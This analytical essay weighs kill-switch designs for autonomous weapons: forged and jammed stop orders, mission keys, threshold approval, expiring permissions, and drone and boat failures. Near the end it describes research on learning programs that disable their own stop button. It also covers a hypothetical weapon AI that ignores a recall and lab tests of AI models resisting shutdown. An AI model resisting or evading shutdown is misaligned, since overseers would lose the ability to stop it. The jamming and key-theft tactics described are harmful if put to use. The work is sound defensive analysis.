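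One faulty software update from a legitimate supplier accidentally caused about 30 times as much delay on the railway as all 1,971 false Radio-Stop signals put together. A signature on the update wouldn't have helped, because the supplier really had sent it. Almost anyone with the right radio could send a Radio-Stop signal, but it stopped only the trains nearby. The update disrupted much of the network through the control centres, where very few people could install software. A universal kill switch would reach even further than that update, so its owner should worry less about outsiders with radios than about the few people and companies who could affect every weapon.

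Suppliers may also hide a switch in their products. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes 30 Polish trains that would not run after a competitor of the manufacturer won the maintenance contract and serviced them. The trains were in working order, so the competitor hired hackers to examine the software. The hackers concluded that the manufacturer might have programmed false faults to immobilise a train under certain conditions, such as standing for more than ten days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. The suspected motive was to win back the maintenance work. The audit office did not investigate these suspicions.

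If the hackers were right, the trains contained a kill switch that worked without a radio signal and without the owner's knowledge. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it, because a train that never spent ten days at one of those workshops would have run normally. An army testing a drone at home could likewise miss a fault that appeared only over enemy territory.

A hidden switch in a chip would be harder to find than one in software, because the owner can't read the chip's instructions. Alam notes that attackers have begun to target hardware with backdoors (hidden entry points) and trojans (malicious circuits). Vignard warns that every commercial component is a potential weakness, whether someone planted a flaw or made a mistake. This matters more for autonomous weapons because much of their technology comes from civilian companies that did not design it to military standards.

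There is much less evidence that anyone has used such a switch in a war. According to an often-repeated story, a hidden switch in its chips disabled Syrian radar before an Israeli air raid in 2007. That remains a suspicion, since an enemy could have produced the same effect by jamming the radar or breaking into its network. The story explains why a government might distrust foreign chips, but it isn't evidence of how common hidden switches are.

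### A captured weapon

An enemy with a laboratory can examine a crashed drone for as long as it likes. If the drones share a secret code instead of relying on signatures, designers can slow the enemy down by encrypting the memory that holds the code, but the drone must be able to decrypt the code to use it. The enemy may also be able to infer the code from physical traces, such as the power a chip uses while it calculates.

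Even if a captured drone holds no useful secrets, the enemy can look for flaws in its software without alerting the owner, and then use them against the rest of the force. The owner might suspect this whenever a drone goes missing, but an army that loses dozens a day can't treat every loss as a compromise. It can instead design its system on the assumption that the enemy already has one of its drones and knows how the software works. Engineers have long made the same assumption about codes, which should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key.

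### Has anyone seized a military kill switch?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy seizing a military kill switch and using it to stop weapons. This is only limited reassurance, because few armies are known to have a switch that could stop many weapons at once, so enemies have had few to seize. A victim would also want to hide the incident, and if a few drones crashed during heavy jamming, even their owner might not know why.

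The Polish cases show that people, some with no obvious military purpose, will repeatedly abuse an unprotected stop command, and that repairing a shared system can take years. They can't show how likely an enemy is to defeat a well-designed military switch, because Radio-Stop had no authentication to defeat. An enemy may also try harder than these cases suggest, because a false stop could win a battle, whereas a false railway signal usually gains the sender nothing.

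A lack of stolen or forged stop commands would be informative only if there had been many opportunities for one. Suppose ten armies had each operated a universal switch for five years, and nobody had seized one. Even if each army had a 6% chance of a seizure every year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. In the earlier example of a major battle, the switch was worth having only if the chance of a false stop was below one in 800. To establish that from experience alone, with the same one-in-twenty risk of being wrong, an army would have to fight about 2,400 such battles without a false stop.

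## What happens when the signal is lost or the stop fires by mistake?

An enemy who can't steal or forge a stop command can still try jamming, which needs no key. Its effect depends on which form of kill switch the weapon has:

| | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop command** | The weapon runs until the owner orders it to stop. | The weapon keeps running even if the owner orders it to stop (a missed stop). |
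| **Expiring permission** | The weapon runs for as long as the owner renews its permission. | The weapon stops when its current permission runs out, even if the owner wants it to continue (a false stop). |

A weapon that stops receiving a signal can't determine the cause. The enemy may be jamming the signal, a hill may be blocking it, a shell may have hit headquarters, or the owner may have deliberately stopped renewing the weapon's permission. The designer has to decide beforehand what the weapon should do when no signal arrives.

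Authentication doesn't help against jamming, because it checks who sent a message and a jammed weapon receives none. An army could give a weapon both a stop command and a permission to operate that expires unless renewed. The army could then stop the weapon quickly while the link worked, but jamming would still shut it down once the permission ran out.

A receiver can sometimes tell interference from ordinary silence, so a designer might make the weapon stop when the radio is quiet and continue when someone is jamming the signal. But then a thief could keep a stolen weapon running by placing a jammer next to it, much as a terrorist could use a jammer to escape a GPS limit on a Stinger missile.

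A false stop caused by jamming is less damaging than one caused by a stolen key. It affects only the weapons within the jammer's range, and drones that have only landed can take off again when the jamming ends. The owner will probably also notice the jamming and can look for the transmitter. However, an enemy can jam every day, while stealing a key may take years.

In the earlier example of a major battle, the switch prevented 2.5 deaths on average because it worked only half the time. Jamming can't stop a permission from running out, so an expiring permission could prevent as many as 5. But with an expiring permission, jamming would almost certainly cause false stops. If it grounds 40 of the army's 1,000 drones and 20 people die as a result, the permission causes four times as many deaths as it prevents. It would be worth having only if grounding those 40 drones led to fewer than five deaths,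 which is plausible on a quiet part of the front but not where troops are under attack.

### What a weapon does when its link fails

Designers can choose among five behaviours for a weapon that has lost its link:

| Behaviour | Risk to bystanders | Risk of capture | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | High if the weapon chooses its own targets, lower if a person has already chosen one | Low until it crashes or runs out of power | Very little, unless the owner wants to stop it |
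| Loiter | Low at first, but it must eventually come down somewhere | Moderate | A delay, and a target that stays in one area |
| Return | Low if it can navigate safely | Low if it gets home | An area free of these weapons while the jamming lasts |
| Land or idle | Low in an empty field, high on a road or in a shipping lane | High | A stopped weapon, and perhaps a captured one |
| Self-destruct | High near people, low over open sea | Very low | A destroyed weapon |

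Jamming benefits the enemy most when weapons self-destruct after losing contact. If ten drones costing $50,000 each do so, the enemy has destroyed $500,000 worth of equipment by jamming alone. Self-destruction makes more sense for a weapon whose electronics would be worth more to the enemy than the weapon itself.

A drone that returns home whenever it loses contact can't attack anything with a jammer beside it, so the enemy would put jammers next to whatever it most wanted to protect. If the enemy also jammed satellite navigation, the drone might not find its way back.

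Loitering suits short gaps in the signal, such as when a drone passes behind a ridge. A designer could have the drone circle for two minutes, then head home, and land early only if its battery is nearly empty. This prevents many accidental stops, but an enemy who knows the sequence can send the drone home by jamming the signal for longer than two minutes.

One compromise is the Pentagon's earlier rule that a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link may attack only targets an operator has already chosen. This limits the harm to bystanders and gives the enemy little reason to start jamming once the operator has chosen a target. The rule is much less useful for a weapon designed to find its own targets, because jamming defeats it by leaving it with nothing it may attack.

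### Jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Anduril estimates that jamming and other electronic attacks early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company was answering criticism of its products, so it had a reason to blame the conditions. But RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* also describes jamming as the main problem. It reports that Ukraine's security service abandoned Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost communications and could not strike their targets, though Anduril says they hit a significant number of Russian targets.

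An autonomous drone that needed its permission renewed by radio would be vulnerable to the same jamming. Even if it could navigate and recognise a tank without help, it would stop when its permission expired.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Each drone trails a cable back to its operator, and a jammer can't interfere with the signal in the cable. The operator can therefore send a stop command reliably, and an enemy can't forge one by radio. Because each cable leads to a different operator, no single radio signal could stop all the drones, but headquarters would have to pass a force-wide stop down the chain of command. A drone can also go only as far as its cable, and the designer still has to choose one of the five behaviours above in case the cable breaks.

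In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. It relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. In a mesh, a stop command can reach each drone by several routes, so it may get through even if jamming blocks some of them.

Ukraine has put more effort into onboard guidance. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with its own camera that attaches to another maker's drone and keeps it locked on to a target. The company says the module costs from $150, adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone, and raises hit rates two to five times. These are the seller's figures, but even a doubled hit rate would easily justify the price. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Some of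 that rise may come from better guidance, and some from more drones having it.

With most of these drones, a person still chooses the target and the software takes over for the last few seconds. In the ministry's September tests, a drone had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so if jamming begins after lock-on at that distance, the operator loses the ability to call off the attack for only those 18 seconds.

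A drone that also finds its own target can fly the whole way without a link. The enemy then has no link to jam and no signals that reveal the operator's location. Staying hidden is a weaker reason to leave out a kill switch, though, because the drone could receive a stop command without transmitting, and the transmitter could be far from the operator. The drone would have to transmit only if its owner wanted to see through its camera or confirm that it had stopped.

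Because jamming disables drones that depend on a radio link, armies have good reason to replace them with drones that work without one, which are the hardest to stop.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one drone approached, its software selected its target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise, Hindustan Times reports, citing a New York Times investigation.

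The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It hit the wall of an apartment building instead and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries.

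Investigators found video cameras on the drones but no antennas for contacting an operator. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the missing antennas don't prove that the software chose the target, because a drone without them could follow a preprogrammed route. The stronger evidence comes from an onboard computer that the Russians had not encrypted, which held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack.

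However, that computer may not have come from the drone that killed three people. Hindustan Times implies that investigators found such computers in two drones from the same group, while The Insider says they came from other Russian drones. Rzeczpospolita says the journalists saw them in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The conclusion about the fatal drone may therefore rest partly on its similarity to others. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this would be true only if investigators confirmed the findings.

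No remote switch could have stopped a drone without a receiver, and a time limit set before launch would not have helped either. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about eight and a half minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front line to the station, and any limit that let it get there would also have allowed the attack.

Even a perfect kill switch might not have saved these three people, because its owner would have had to want to use it. Russia's operators had sent the drones to that station, and local authorities told reporters that such drones' targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. An operator watching the video might have aborted when the drone turned towards the apartment building, but nothing suggests that anyone would have called off the attack on the station.

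The computer also shows why an industry-wide switch would be hard to enforce. It is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a consumer product that sells for as little as $249. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers there can get it through resale markets. A law that required weapons manufacturers to install a switch would not reach someone who builds a drone from parts like this. Because the memory was unencrypted, anyone who recovered the computer could have read a shared stop code if the Russians had stored one there.

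### Drone boats that stopped by themselves

Weapons can also stop without enemy interference. In 2025 the US Navy had a series of accidents while testing drone boats off California, and some of the boats stopped when they should have kept going.

In May the Navy was launching 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Boats rejected commands and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing* reports that more than a dozen malfunctioned. RazomUA says they had entered a fail-safe mode, so the safeguard may have worked as designed after something else went wrong.

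The idling boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night to tow them to shore, finishing at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report that, unless the software was corrected and checked immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that a software fault had made it necessary to tow several boats, that engineers had fixed it before testing resumed, and that exercises like this are the right place to find such problems. That is a reasonable defence of a test, but a single fault disabled more than a dozen boats at once, which is a common-mode failure, and the Navy could not have sent tugs to collect them in a battle.

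Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* of a mistaken message that started a drone boat on 23 June. A towboat was pulling the drone out of a harbour, with the drone's autonomy switched off, when an operator on the dock sent a message that released the safety lock. The drone's software took over. It required the drone to stay 80 metres from other objects, but the drone was still tied to the towboat. The drone sped away, swerved from side to side, capsized the towboat and threw its captain into the water. Then it turned back towards him. Another captain steered his boat between the drone and the man, and a third towboat pulled him out. The episode lasted three minutes.

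The Navy told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the drone had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company. The captain, who was in the most danger from the drone, had no way to take control of it. Engineers later added a physical button to the boats to block such accidental commands. Such a button is hard to trigger by mistake from a distance, but it works only where somebody can reach it, such as in a harbour.

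In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reports. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software that controlled them. It is unclear whether a safeguard caused the stall. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. A crewed ship would usually try to avoid a stalled boat, but a drone can do this only if it detects the boat or receives a message that it has stopped.

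In the August case, a worldwide Starlink outage, not the boats' own software, left two dozen drone boats drifting for almost an hour, according to Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, which draws on internal Navy documents. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to his questions. The Pentagon's chief information officer said that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network. But Starlink had already struggled in April to carry data from several of the Navy's boats at once, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*.

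These boats all depended on the same network, so its failure had much the same effect as a universal kill switch, even though no one had sent a stop command. An army that gave every weapon a separate key could still lose them all at once if it sent every renewal through one satellite service.

A network with high average uptime can still have outages long enough to stop every drone in the air. Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, which still allows for almost nine hours of outages a year. A drone with a ten-minute permission would keep operating through gaps of a few seconds, provided headquarters kept resending the renewal, but eight one-hour outages would each stop every drone in the air. The owner therefore needs to know how long outages last and how many weapons each one affects, as well as the average uptime.

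### Cars that would not start

In late November 2025 hundreds of Porsches in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities would not start, or suddenly lost engine power, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Their factory-fitted alarms had lost contact with a satellite system. Carscoops reports that the alarm, found in models dating back to 2013, immobilises the engine if it loses the signal.

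That design makes some sense against thieves, who may block the signal so that nobody can track the car. Porsche's product page *Car Connect Services* lists jamming among the signs of theft that the alarm can detect. But the alarm evidently could not distinguish a thief's jammer from a fault in the service. Zittrain's proposal for tanks has the same weakness, since a tank that needs renewals from satellites would also stop if the satellites failed. It would keep working until its permission expired, though, which might give engineers time to restore the service.

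A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest car dealership group, said someone might have disabled the cars deliberately. No evidence had emerged for this, and nobody had yet established the cause. According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche said that its German parent company was not responsible, because the cars had a system specific to Russia, and that other markets were unaffected. The suspicion is understandable, since Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An army whose imported weapons stopped in the same way would have even more reason to suspect the supplier, and might waste time looking for sabotage when the cause was a fault.

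Some owners got their cars working by rebooting or disabling the alarm, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. A thief with enough time could do the same. Armies would have this problem with any kill switch that soldiers can override in the field. The override would let soldiers restart their weapons after a false stop, but an enemy who captured a weapon and learned the procedure could use it to undo a genuine stop.

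## Which designs limit the damage if the switch is compromised?

Changes to a kill switch that make false stops rarer or less harmful, such as an override that soldiers can use in the field, usually make missed stops more likely. But a designer can sometimes greatly reduce one kind of error while adding only a little of the other.

### Separate keys for each weapon or mission

Separate keys make it very unlikely that an army will lose all its weapons at once, and changing the keys for each mission further limits the damage from a theft. Before twenty drones take off, headquarters creates a signing key for that mission and loads the matching verification key into the drones. When they return, it deletes the signing key. A spy who copies the key can stop only those twenty drones during that mission, so an enemy can't save a stolen key for a decisive battle.

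Mission keys make a force-wide stop harder. Suppose 1,000 drones are flying fifty missions of twenty drones each, and headquarters has a 2% chance of being unable to use any given mission's key, perhaps because its holder is dead or a clerk recorded it wrongly. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least one mission keeps flying after a ceasefire is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. On average, one mission will miss the order to stop.

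An army also needs a way to replace a key that an enemy has stolen, and anyone who can replace keys has great power over the weapons. In the smart-meter paper from Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and Fuloria imagine an attacker who takes over a country's central control system, switches off tens of millions of meters, and then orders them to change their keys to a value the energy companies don't know. The companies can no longer turn the power back on remotely, so electricians have to wire around the meters one house at a time. A weapon should therefore never accept a key change from someone who holds only the stop key.

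In the same paper, Anderson and Fuloria consider having each meter recognise all six of Britain's big energy suppliers, so that any of them could rescue the customers of one that has lost its key. But a thief who stole one supplier's key could then use the rescue procedure to take over another's meters. They suggest requiring two suppliers to act together, or one supplier and the regulator. The regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand takeovers a day. They also suggest keeping a backup key in a vault, as Microsoft did for Windows updates. A backup key can stay offline because nobody needs it in a hurry.

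Any such system has a top key that can certify all the others. Someone who steals it can certify their own stop key for every mission, so fifty mission keys under a single top key are much less independent than they look. A military could give its air force and navy different top keys, kept by different people. A thief would then have to steal both keys to stop everything, but a legitimate force-wide stop would also need both services to act.

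### Threshold control

Under threshold control, an order is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders approve it. Frankel's split destruct codes used the same idea. Suppose five officers hold keys and, independently, each has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unreachable when a stop is needed. An enemy can forge the order by compromising *k* officers, and the army can't stop its weapons if it reaches fewer than *k*.

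If the rule is three of five, the chance of forgery is the chance that an enemy has compromised three, four or five officers:

**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%**

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three officers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The same method gives the other results:

| Approvals needed | Risk of forgery | Risk of being unable to stop |
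|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one makes forgery almost 200 times less likely, and the army fails to assemble them less than 1% of the time. Requiring five further reduces the already small risk of forgery, but leaves the army unable to stop its weapons two times in five.

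The best number of approvals depends on how many deaths a false stop would cause. In the earlier example of a major battle, a successful stop saved 100 lives and a false stop caused 2,000 deaths. If forgery is the only cause of false stops, a switch that needs three approvals prevents about 2.5 deaths on average and causes 2.3, so it is barely worth having. With four approvals, it prevents 2.3 and causes 0.06. With five, it prevents only 1.5, because the army so often can't reach all five approvers. On peacetime patrol, where a false stop causes two deaths, three approvals are slightly better than two or four.

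Approvals also take time. Under a three-of-five rule, the order goes out only after a third officer approves it, which is acceptable for a scheduled ceasefire but much too slow for a drone diving at the wrong convoy. An army could let one operator stop the five drones they supervise and require three approvals to stop more than that.

These figures hold only if the officers fail independently, and in practice they may not. If they took the same training course, one trick may fool them all. If they approve orders through the same network, an intruder may reach all five at once, and a power cut may cut them all off. An enemy who captures the headquarters where they work can threaten them together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises all five officers. Then the risk of forgery can't fall below 1% however many approvals the rule requires, and in the battle example the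 switch causes at least 20 deaths on average and averts fewer than three. A 5% chance that their shared network is down would raise the risk of being unable to stop the weapons under the three-of-five rule from 0.86% to 5.8%.

The army can put the officers in different buildings, with different equipment and commanders. That makes a single failure less likely to affect several of them, though it may also make each officer harder to reach. Separating them won't help if all five are loyal but an enemy deceives them into ordering a stop.

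Threshold control has the opposite effect on permissions that the officers have to renew. If three of the five must approve each renewal, 0.86% becomes the chance that the army fails to send one, and 0.12% becomes the chance that an enemy can keep renewing permission for a weapon that the army wants to stop.

### How long should a permission last?

Suppose each renewal lets a drone operate for six hours, and headquarters sends one every hour. A drone that loses contact can then operate for another five to six hours, depending on when it was last renewed. For example, a drone renewed at 10:00 can run until 16:00, whether it loses contact at 10:01 or 10:59.

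The length of each permission limits how long a rogue weapon can operate after headquarters stops renewing it, and also how long a weapon still under its owner's control can operate while jammed. Shorter permissions stop rogue weapons sooner but make the rest easier to disable by jamming. With one-hour permissions renewed every ten minutes, a captured drone stops within an hour of its last renewal, but so does any drone whose renewals are jammed.

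A designer can set how long a permission lasts by adding one renewal interval to the longest interruption the force should survive, since the link may fail just before a renewal is due. With hourly renewals, drones need permissions of at least two hours to keep working through a one-hour satellite outage. If an enemy can jam the link for a whole day, they need 25 hours, which gives a thief a day to use a stolen weapon. A drone with a 40-minute battery will run out of power before a two-hour permission expires if it took off with a fresh renewal, so the time limit matters only if someone captures the drone and recharges it.

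A weapon's permissions can expire at different times. A drone might lose permission to choose new targets after thirty minutes without contact but keep permission to fly for six hours. Jamming would then end its attacks fairly soon but leave it time to get home. The enemy could still protect an area by jamming the drone, but would be less likely to capture it.

Every expiring permission depends on a clock. If a captor can set the clock back, the permission never ends, and if the drone gets the time from satellite signals, spoofing those signals might end the permission early. An internal clock that no outside signal can change avoids both problems, as long as it stays accurate and the captor can't tamper with the hardware.

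*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), a proposal about artificial superintelligence, combines a stop command with an expiring permission. A device would enter a safe mode if it received a worldwide broadcast or if its local timer did not receive a regular all-clear. In safe mode, the device would be protected against a superintelligence, but its users could keep working. An enemy could attack a weapon with the same combination either by forging the command or by jamming the all-clear.

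### A limit on how many weapons one order can stop

British smart meters already have a limit of this kind. The DCC, the company that carries messages between energy suppliers and meters, counts the commands passing through its system. SECCo's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) explains that suppliers and the DCC set a maximum number for a given period. If a supplier exceeds it, the DCC holds those commands and any later ones of the same type, and emails the supplier. According to SECCo's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, the rules cover each user's commands and the total across all users. Without a limit on the total, an attacker who controlled several suppliers could send many commands while staying under each supplier's limit.

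A military relay could likewise limit stop orders, for example to 50 in ten minutes unless a second authority raises the limit. A thief with the stop key could ground 50 drones out of 1,000, and the relay would then hold further orders until someone had investigated.

Such a limit can cause missed stops. If the relay holds every order after the fiftieth, it also holds a genuine order to stop a drone that is heading for a school. If it counts orders before checking their signatures, an enemy without any key could use up the limit by sending invalid orders. And if it releases 50 orders every ten minutes, the last of 1,000 drones gets its ceasefire order more than three hours after the first. The army would need to raise the limit before a planned ceasefire, and three-of-five approval would be a good way to authorize that.

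The relay also has to count weapons instead of messages, because a limit of 50 messages would not stop a single broadcast addressed to every drone. A thief could still bypass the relay with their own transmitter, so the drones should accept only orders signed by both the relay and headquarters.

Someone also has to set the limit. DCC's *ECoS ADT User Guidelines 2023* (2023) says that if a supplier didn't set one for critical commands, the system let through any number of them. The DCC planned to change the default to zero, so that the system would hold every critical command until the supplier set a limit. Zero is the safer default for meters because a delayed command rarely hurts anyone. But an army that used the same default and forgot to set a limit could be unable to stop any of its drones in an emergency.

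A delay can also contain a false order. The Light Blue Touchpaper paper suggests that a meter should warn a household fourteen days before moving it to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect. For a planned ceasefire, drones could receive an order at 11:00 to stop at noon, and headquarters could cancel it if nobody there had sent it. The enemy could jam the cancellation, but would have to keep jamming the whole force. Emergency stops can't wait an hour, so they would instead need a low limit on how many drones one order could stop.

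### Disarming instead of destroying

Reversible disarming makes a false stop less deadly, though it doesn't prevent one. In the battle example, a false stop killed 2,000 people because the drones were out of action. If the battle lasts ten hours, the deaths are spread evenly over that time, and the army can restart its drones in half an hour, a false stop kills 100 people instead. With a 5% chance of a false stop, the switch then causes 5 deaths on average rather than 100, which is still more than the 2.5 it prevents. An enemy would attack during that half hour, so the true number of deaths from a false stop would be higher than 100, but probably far lower than if the drones had blown themselves up.

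Restarting the drones doesn't help if an enemy who has stolen the stop key can send the stop order again. The army has to replace the stolen key before restarting them, or at least tell the restarted drones to ignore it. It also needs a separate key for restarting, because an enemy who stole a single key for both jobs could restart drones the army had stopped on purpose.

Some weapons might also have a limited local override. Prepayment meters commonly have a button that supplies about 20 extra kilowatt-hours after the credit runs out, according to the Light Blue Touchpaper paper. A gun defending a base could have a similar button that lets its crew fire for ten more minutes after a stop order, but only once. That might be enough to survive an attack timed to coincide with a false stop. The button would also let a captor, or a crew firing at the wrong target, fire for ten more minutes.

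The risk of capture is the best argument for making a stopped weapon destroy itself, but the scheme in Musandu's *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) relies on the weapon to identify who has captured it. A timer would be simpler. A drone that had landed on a stop order could wait an hour to be restarted, then erase its keys and targeting software without exploding. If the order was false, the owner would have an hour to restore the drone to full use. After that, the owner would still have the airframe, unless the enemy had reached it first.

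### Limits built into the weapon

A weapon can also enforce limits on time, area and number of attacks without receiving any message, which leaves an enemy no stop key to steal or renewal to jam. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, asks states to restrict the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Such limits matter more for these weapons than for others because, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

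Limits work best when combined. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for thirty minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If it also has to stay inside a square five kilometres on each side, the area shrinks to 25 square kilometres. If each drone can attack only once, as with small drones that explode when they attack, 100 drones can make at most 100 attacks, however badly their software fails.

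The area limit is the easiest to defeat because, unlike a counter or a clock, it depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. An enemy who spoofs satellite navigation might cause a false stop by making the drone appear to have crossed the boundary. Spoofing could also make the drone appear to be inside the area after it has left, so that it doesn't stop. A drone can check satellite positions against its own record of speed and direction, which catches large jumps but may miss a slow drift.

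The Geneva draft also says a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, including through machine learning while it operates. How much this restricts a weapon depends on the parameters. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye understood a related paragraph in the final text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human had already authorised. If a commander had authorised a week of attacks across a whole province, those parameters would prevent very little.

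If a human can change the weapon's time and area limits by radio, an enemy who steals the key for doing so could widen them. A safer design lets remote messages only shorten the time or shrink the area, and requires physical access to extend either. A thief could then cause false stops but could not send the weapon outside its original area. The drawback is that a commander could not remotely extend a patrol that was going well.

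Limits that nobody can change after launch, like a preloaded ceasefire timetable, can't respond to a ceasefire agreed later.

### A separate stop circuit

A valid stop order can fail if it has to pass through the same software that flies the mission and picks the targets, because a crash, a programming error or an intruder in that software can keep the weapon from carrying it out.

Industrial machines avoid this problem. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which tests ways to halt AI agents from outside, compares an AI kill switch to emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. In those cases, the power to halt a process lies outside it. A factory saw, for example, stops when someone cuts its power, whatever its control program is doing.

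The equivalent in a weapon would be a small circuit with its own receiver and battery. It would check the signature on a stop order and then open a switch in the wiring between the mission computer and the trigger or warhead. The mission computer could not close that switch or reprogram the circuit. In a drone, the circuit should probably leave a basic autopilot running, because cutting the motor would drop the drone on whatever was below.

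A separate circuit becomes more important if the mission software learns. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) explain how a learning program could learn to disable its own kill switch without anyone intending it. The program earns points for doing its task and sometimes tries random actions. An operator occasionally presses a stop button, which makes the program lose points. If a random action happens to block the operator's way to the button, that run lasts longer and earns more points, so the program becomes more likely to repeat that action, even if it doesn't know the button exists.

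Their test world was a simple grid in which the program earned ten points for each step spent on a target square and lost one for each step elsewhere. In a run of 1,000 steps without interruptions, it scored 9,967. When the simulated human used the button only after training, the score fell to 5,655, but the program did not disable the button because it had never learned that doing so would help. A program that was still learning would have a strong incentive to disable it, since the interruptions cut the score by 43%. This suggests that an army can avoid much of the problem by freezing a weapon's software before deployment and by not letting interruptions affect its score in training.

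Riedl and Harrison propose instead that the button switch the program's sensors and controls to a simulation, where the program keeps earning points while a human moves the real robot. A convincing simulation of a battlefield would be very hard to build into a drone. Cutting the software off from the physical machine is still worth copying, because the stop then doesn't depend on what the software does next.

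*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies the concern to weapons through a hypothetical scenario in which commanders try to recall a unit after a confrontation eases. The unit's software treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs" and continues to operate. The paper reports no test in which a weapon did this, and its summary table overstates the case by listing AI resistance to shutdown without qualification. The scenario requires software that weighs a recall against its other goals, whereas many weapons have a fixed instruction to stop when the order arrives. Some AI systems have failed to comply with shutdown instructions in laboratory tests since 2025, but those tests did not involve weapons. An army doesn't need to know how likely such behaviour is if the stop circuit works independently of the AI.

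However, the circuit can't stop a weapon that is out of contact. A drone that learns in the field might start flying low behind hills, where stop orders rarely arrive, because its missions last longer there. Putting the permission timer inside the stop circuit would address this, since staying out of contact would then shorten the mission.

Adding a separate stop circuit makes a weapon more likely to stop when ordered, but also more likely to stop by mistake. If the mission software fails to carry out 5% of valid stop orders and the circuit fails to carry out 2%, both will fail only 0.1% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. But if each also has a 0.1% chance of causing a false stop, the combined chance is almost 0.2%. That is usually a good trade for one weapon. If every drone in a force used the same circuit, however, a single flaw could affect them all, so the army would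 want the circuit to be simple enough for engineers to check completely.

### Stopping a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Headquarters may be in contact with only a few of them, so a stop order has to pass from drone to drone. If each relay takes half a second and the farthest drone is ten relays away, the order can reach the whole swarm in five seconds.

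A faulty or captured drone can fail to pass on a real order or pass on a fake one. Signatures largely solve the problem of fake orders if every drone checks headquarters' original signature instead of trusting its neighbour. Sending each order by several routes makes it less likely that a real one is blocked. If each route has a 10% chance of containing a faulty drone, three independent routes all fail only 0.1% of the time. The real figure could be much higher if an enemy can choose which drones to compromise, because it would pick the ones where the routes meet. Giving drones permission to operate that expires unless renewed limits the harm from a blocked stop order, since a drone that never gets the order will still lose its permission, provided headquarters has stopped issuing renewals. A faulty drone could also report that its neighbours had landed when they were still flying, so headquarters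 needs a signed confirmation from each one.

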